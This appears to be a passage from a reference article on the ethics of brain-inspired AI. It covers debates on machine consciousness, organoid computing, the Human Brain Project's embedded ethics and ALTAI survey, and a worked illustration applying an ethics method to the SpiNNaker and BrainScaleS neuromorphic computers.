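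Farisco, Evers and Changeux ask whether AI could be conscious at all. They rule out replicating human consciousness at the present stage of AI but leave open a profoundly different kind, which they expect to be difficult to develop. Human consciousness, they argue, depends on a brain with great chemical diversity, a long development after birth, and a body whose emotions give value to what happens to it. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove a machine would need these features. They also suggest that consciousness may have evolved to help brains with limited memory and processing capacity. A computer with far more of both might unconsciously perform tasks that humans can do only with conscious effort, so skilled behaviour is weak evidence that a machine is conscious.

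They nevertheless think AI, including neuromorphic systems, may reach "minimal consciousness". They attribute this level to rats and mice, which can form representations of what they see and hear, store them, and use them to approach or avoid things. They also compare it to the level of a human fetus at 25 to 30 weeks, which they think would perceive pain. They don't say whether a machine at this level could feel pain, although they see no sign that AI has any emotional stake in the world.

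They advise researchers to avoid, for now, using the same general word "consciousness" for humans and machines. They also advise stating the key differences and specifying which dimension, scale and level of consciousness a system might have. In *Preliminaries to artificial consciousness* (2024), Evers, Farisco and colleagues similarly advise against sorting systems into conscious and non-conscious. They suggest studying one component at a time, such as awareness, which they think requires at least the intentional use of information to achieve goals.

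Salles and Farisco call this kind of work "responsible conceptualization", meaning the clarification of concepts to improve both the ethical debate and the science. If consciousness depends on biology, worries about conscious AI are groundless. If it depends on the right kind of computation, or has several dimensions that engineers could replicate separately, the worries may be premature but not misplaced. Salles and Farisco find a similar problem with the word "learning", which may lead people to credit AI with experience or even wisdom.

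Integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, would make brain-like hardware ethically special. It identifies consciousness with the information that a system generates as a whole, beyond what its parts generate. Farisco, Evers and Changeux explain that the theory implies a digital simulation of a brain cannot be conscious, but a neuromorphic computer made of neuron-like physical elements could be. Two machines might then behave identically even though only one is conscious. However, the theory is controversial, and Evers and colleagues warn against circular reasoning. A researcher who measures integrated information in a chip and concludes that the chip is conscious has assumed the theory without testing it.

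Farisco, Evers and Changeux recommend brain features that could speed up the development of conscious AI. They mention possible benefits, such as a better understanding of biological consciousness, and the danger that machines with intentions of their own might not favour human interests. But they postpone a deeper discussion of whether to pursue artificial consciousness. Anyone applying the 2024 method to such a project would have to start with that question.

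### Computing with living neurons

Some researchers use real neurons instead of copying them. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Patel, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025) reviews work in which laboratories grow neurons, sometimes as small three-dimensional tissues called organoids, and connect them to computers. The company Cortical Labs, for example, showed that a network of about 800,000 cultured neurons could learn a task like the video game Pong within minutes.

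Brain-inspired chips and organoids both raise the question of whether they could have experiences, but the reasons for doubt are different. A sceptic can argue that a chip's silicon is the wrong material. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* counters that a simulated process can perform a similar function to a biological one, so the physical difference alone doesn't show that biology is necessary. An organoid is made of the same material as a human brain, so the doubt has to be about whether the tissue is large enough or organised in the right way.

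Patel and colleagues say there is no evidence that existing systems have morally relevant traits. Two of the seven authors work for Cortical Labs, which has an interest in that conclusion, but the group does propose developing objective measures of such traits and deciding what people would owe to a system that had them. They want researchers to agree on terminology first. Salles and Farisco describe a dispute over whether "sentience" was a suitable word for goal-directed activity in cultured neurons, because people often use the word for a kind of consciousness that matters morally.

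Using living neurons also raises questions about donors' consent and privacy. Patel and colleagues point out that stem cell donors may not have known that laboratories would use their cells for computing, and that the tissue may preserve genetic information about a donor's cognitive or neurological traits. A chip that implements a published learning rule has no donor, but a model fitted to brain recordings from particular people would raise similar questions.

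## Using the method in a research project

Farisco and colleagues posted their paper four months before the Human Brain Project ended, so most of the project's experience with ethical analysis came from using other tools. That experience still shows what happens when someone asks the builders of brain-inspired systems about ethics. Bernd Stahl and Antonia Leach, who were among those who asked, also co-authored the method.

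### Ethicists inside the scientific teams

Until 2020 the HBP kept most of its ethics work in a separate division. It then reorganised into nine work packages, or groups of related tasks, and placed ethicists inside several of the scientific ones. According to Stahl (2022), in *Realising Ethics and Responsible Innovation in a Large Neuroinformatics Project*, the work package on brain modelling gained a task on the social impact of personalised brain models, and the one on cognition gained a task on neuroethics. Work Package 3, which covered brain-inspired learning, robots and chips, gained a task on the "ethics and philosophy of AI and bio-inspired modelling". In a brochure of its publications, the Human Brain Project (2023) calls this change a sign of success.

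Each work package also had ethics rapporteurs, who kept a one-page list of ethical issues and discussed it with the ethics director and an outside advisory board. *Overview of ethical issues across the HBP* (Guerrero, 2023) brought these lists together. Researchers in Work Package 3 felt that many of their tasks were "too fundamental to raise clear ethical challenges". They expected no feasible applications before their funding ended and thought it problematic to speculate beyond that. Ethicists, however, want to start early enough to be useful but not so early that nobody can anticipate anything. Uncertainty about applications also makes it hard to assess dual use, which the HBP defines broadly to include harmful political, security, intelligence and military uses of civilian research.

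Farisco was a rapporteur for the work package on cognition. According to its list, new brain-inspired AI designs could raise ethical issues, but the work package had not identified any specific ones. A month later, Farisco and his colleagues posted a paper with several tables of such issues. This suggests that ethical issues are easier to find in brain-inspired AI as a whole than in one team's current work.

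The HBP's Foresight Lab, at King's College London, had found a partial way round this problem. It invited scientists and engineers whose work seemed likely to raise dual-use issues to help write scenarios resembling science fiction, for example about security risks from open-access supercomputers. In Bitsch's anthology, members of the lab report considerable awareness and concern among these researchers. The lab had chosen people with reason to be concerned, but the approach makes sense because a researcher who can't predict the uses of a learning rule can still discuss a use that somebody else describes.

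Ethicists and roboticists in the project also wrote *Ethical and Social Aspects of Neurorobotics* together (Aicardi, Akintoye and colleagues, 2020). Neurorobotics connects models of brain circuits to real or simulated robot bodies. The group asked which distinctive ethical issues this raises and concluded that they were "neither radically novel nor surprising", although neurorobotics might worsen existing concerns about worker safety, reliability and unconscious bias. Stahl co-wrote both this paper and the 2024 one, whose bolder conclusion is that brain-inspired AI does raise new issues. The conclusions differ partly because Aicardi and colleagues deal mostly with foreseeable applications, such as factory robots that work beside people. They also ask whether anyone should be able to patent a control structure found in all human brains, or in one particular person's. This question comes directly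 from copying the brain, and Farisco and his colleagues leave it out.

The project's main statement on AI was its 2021 Opinion on trust and transparency, which the ethics team began in 2019 with help from HBP AI researchers. Achim Rosemann, another co-author of the method, describes the Opinion in Bitsch's anthology. The Opinion made six recommendations, three of which set out research on the ethics of selling AI developed in the project and transferring it to other countries. The team followed up with interviews, a survey and a November 2022 workshop on brain-inspired AI and robotics. Stahl and Leach (2022) report in *Assessing the ethical and social concerns of artificial intelligence in neuroinformatics research* that work on the Opinion revealed little agreement about which parts of the HBP counted as AI or where in the project people were doing it.

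### The ALTAI survey

In January 2021 ethics reviewers asked the HBP to explain how its AI met the criteria for trustworthiness. The guidance referred to the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), an EU expert group's self-assessment questionnaire for AI developers. It covers seven requirements: human oversight, technical safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental wellbeing, and accountability. Stahl and Leach adapted it into an online survey, which they sent to the whole project in October 2021.

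They received answers from 129 researchers, covering 97 of the project's 114 tasks. They had collected the answers for a report to the European Commission, so they later asked for consent to use them as research data. Their article analyses 115 responses. Of these respondents, 75 said they didn't develop or use AI. The other 40 did, and their work included machine learning, robotics software, neural networks and neuromorphic computing platforms.

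The next question for these 40 was whether their system was designed to interact with people, guide them or make decisions for them in ways that affect people or society. Fourteen said yes, so their systems counted as "significant". The survey ended there for the other 26.

Six of the 14 answers described systems in which a human could intervene in every decision. In three other systems, a human could intervene in the design and monitor the operation. In another three, a human oversaw the system's overall activity and decided when to use it. Two systems were self-learning or autonomous.

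| Question about the system | Answered yes (of 14, unless stated) |
|---|---|
| Could it affect human agency or autonomy? | 4 |
| Could faults, attacks or misuse cause damage? | 8 |
| Could low accuracy have harmful consequences? | 8 |
| Could low reliability have harmful consequences? | 7 |
| Is there a risk of malicious or inappropriate use? | 6 |
| Could it affect privacy, personal integrity or data protection? | 2 |
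| Does it make decisions about its end users? | 4 |
| If so, is it likely to be a "black box"? | 1 of 4 |
| Might its training data be biased or lack diversity? | 4 |
| Might it cause discriminatory outcomes? | 3 |
| Is it accessible to people with a range of abilities? | 7 (3 said no) |
| Could it use subliminal techniques? | 2 |
| Could it harm the environment? | 3 |
| Could it affect people's work? | 6 |
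| Could it harm society or democracy? | 3 |
| Does the team keep records of its development, data and possible impacts? | 13 |
| Are there mechanisms to support ethics and accountability? | 10 |

Anyone who reported a risk also had to explain what they were doing about it. Some gave practical answers, such as a shut-down mechanism for a robot arm or regular tests of changes to the code. Many left the problem to users or a later stage. A platform provider wrote that effects on autonomy depended on the application. Another respondent acknowledged that the data came from particular regions but denied that this raised an issue of discrimination. One of the four without an ethics mechanism explained, "We are training a feed-forward neuronal network. No ethical concerns".

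Stahl and Leach conclude that the researchers knew the main ethical concerns about AI, but many had a limited grasp of how these applied to their own work. They don't generalise statistically from 14 people. They also point out that each person answered alone, although ALTAI recommends a multidisciplinary team, and that they did not do the separate fundamental rights assessment that is supposed to come first.

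The cut from 40 people to 14 is the survey's biggest weakness for anyone interested in brain-inspired AI. A neuromorphic chip doesn't guide people or make decisions for them, and a designer who truthfully said so would never see the questions about energy, misuse or democracy. Yet at least one platform provider did count as significant, so people with similar jobs may have been classified differently. The survey required each respondent to judge whether their technology would have significant consequences, though Stahl and Leach themselves think this is impossible to tell at the research stage.

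The method of Farisco and his colleagues has no such cut-off. Its questions would apply to all 40, starting with how the system works, which researchers can usually answer before there is any product. Another question is why anyone should build the system. ALTAI doesn't include that question, and Stahl and Leach mention the criticism that talk of "trustworthy AI" cuts short debate about whether a technology is desirable.

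However, the instrumental and relational questions would often get the same answer, that it depends on the application. ALTAI also has one clear advantage. In the survey based on it, respondents who saw a risk were asked what they were doing about it, and the four levels include no equivalent question.

### An illustration: SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS

The following example is this reference's own. It shows how the method might work on two real machines, using facts that Guerrero reports about SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS, the HBP's large neuromorphic computers. Researchers could use both through EBRAINS, the research infrastructure that the HBP set up to continue its work.

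Anyone applying the method first has to say what SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS copy from the brain. Both run spiking neural networks, so they imitate how neurons signal. SpiNNaker simulates the neurons digitally, whereas BrainScaleS emulates them with analog circuits. Neither machine is modelled on a particular person's brain, although a researcher might load a network that is. The obvious comparison is with a conventional supercomputer running the same network.

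**Operational level.** SpiNNaker draws at most 100 kilowatts. If it ran at that level all year, it would use 876,000 kilowatt-hours (100 kW × 8,760 hours). Actual use is often lower because operators switch individual boards on and off as needed. BrainScaleS generally needs orders of magnitude less power and runs networks faster than real time. Both systems also need some cooling.

These figures don't yet show that either machine saves energy, because energy is power multiplied by time. A machine that draws 100 kW for an hour uses 100 kilowatt-hours, while one that draws 300 kW for 15 minutes uses 75. The assessor would need measurements for the same network, run to the same accuracy, on each machine and on the supercomputer, and Guerrero doesn't give any. The assessor should also ask which features of neurons the analog circuits leave out.

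At the instrumental level, the main issue is dual use. Guerrero knows of no non-civilian use of such networks but sees clear possibilities for it in future. Anyone who wants access must sign the EBRAINS user agreement, which forbids dual-use applications of concern. But users can run encrypted data through their own scripts, so the operators may not know whether they are keeping to the agreement. Stahl and Leach say such access limits do more to make misuse traceable than to prevent it.

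The user agreement also covers only people who use the machines as a service, so an assessor who looked only at the agreement would overlook hardware that is sold or lent. So far, SpiNNaker hardware has been sold or lent under a strict academic licence. But the boards were developed outside the HBP, under a contract with a British research council that requires no such restriction, so future buyers may not face one.

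At the **relational level**, misplaced trust is more likely among researchers than the public, because few members of the public will ever deal with a computer in a machine room. The rapporteurs for brain modelling worried that models "drift" into uses their makers did not intend, without the users noticing. A doctor might trust a simulated epileptic seizure too much because it ran on a "brain-like" machine. The operators could reduce this risk by stating what the machine leaves out.

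**Societal level.** Remote access lets laboratories use a neuromorphic computer without buying one, which fits the hope that brain-inspired AI will be more widely available. But the operators decide who gets access. SpiNNaker is in the UK, so using it may send personal data outside the EU, although the European Commission considers British data protection adequate.

**Foundational questions.** The justification for modelling the brain depends on the researchers' goal. If they use the machines to study the brain, the brain is the right thing to model, and the question is how accurate the model is. If they use them to improve AI, they have to show that the money is better spent on these machines than on conventional hardware. Nothing about either machine suggests that it is a moral agent.

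Integrated information theory implies that a network running on BrainScaleS could conceivably be conscious, while the same network on SpiNNaker could not. Most people would not restrict access to BrainScaleS because of one disputed theory, but an assessor who wrote only "neuromorphic computer" would miss the difference between the two systems.

### What the user has to supply

The example gives the operators a list of issues, from electricity costs to machine consciousness, but no practical next steps. To work those out, they need several things that Farisco and his colleagues don't provide.

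They have to decide who takes part. An engineer can describe the analog circuits but may never have read the hardware licence, and an ethicist may know neither. For these machines, a sensible group would include an operator, a regular user, whoever negotiates the licences and someone with no stake in the project. The HBP's rapporteurs and advisory board offer a model. But Guerrero found that some researchers in the HBP's Work Package 3 didn't know the project offered help with ethical issues.

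Users of the method also have to rank the issues they find. Farisco and colleagues say that combining practical and foundational ethics will help users to "prioritize" these issues, but they give no criteria for doing so. Their abstract calls the method heuristic, and a heuristic for finding issues doesn't need to rank them. If the method is only meant to find issues, though, they shouldn't present prioritising as one of its benefits.

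Users could supply their own criteria, such as how bad the harm would be, how likely it is and whether anyone can still prevent it. The hardware licence would then probably come first, since the harm could be serious and a restriction is easy to write before a sale but very hard to impose afterwards. The harm from electricity use is certain but limited, and the operators already have a financial reason to reduce it. Consciousness would come last because the evidence for it is so weak, though someone who gave more weight to a tiny chance of creating suffering would rank it higher.

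Stahl's experience suggests why ranking matters. In the HBP's early days, the ethics team considered a "laundry list" of issues but rejected it, mainly because it might be endless and spread their efforts too thin. They later made an "ethics map", which sorted issues by how formally they were regulated and whether they concerned processes or outcomes. Looking back in Bitsch's anthology, Stahl argues more strongly for the laundry list, because ethical issues change slowly and past ones are a good guide to future ones. The four levels make such a list easier to write, but it could still spread a team's efforts too thin if nobody cuts it down.

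The assessor must also decide what counts as evidence. Ten of the 14 survey respondents said their training data had no problem with bias, but the survey included no way to check this. Stahl and Leach found that ALTAI gives little guidance on how likely a consequence must be before someone should act on it, and that nobody was collecting experience from its use. Farisco and his colleagues offer no threshold either. For the two computers, the assessor could at least ask for measured energy per task, records of who uses the service and copies of the licences.

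Finally, someone has to act on the analysis. Farisco and colleagues call for "a monitoring system" to identify ethical issues in good time, but they don't say who should run it or what power it should have. This is a particular problem for research projects because they end. In *Building a responsible innovation toolkit as project legacy*, Stahl and Bitsch (2023) describe an online ethics toolkit that the HBP made for future users of EBRAINS. A few months before the project closed, EBRAINS had not agreed to host the toolkit on its website, and nobody had confirmed the money or staff to keep it up to date. Attendance at the related training sessions was typically less than half the number of sign-ups. Stahl and Bitsch note that EBRAINS could require people to use the tools before giving them access, but that this might drive some away.

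### Reception

The method has had little visible uptake. Farisco, the paper's lead author, and his colleagues cite it in *Is artificial consciousness achievable?*, and INDIAai's *Analyzing the potential of brain inspired AI to raise ethical concerns* presents the paper to readers of an Indian government portal. Searches by title and author found no published use or criticism of the method from 2025 or 2026, although a full search of the works that cite it might find some. The only worked applications found are the paper's own two cases, on language and continual learning, and nobody appears to have tested whether a second team would find the same issues.
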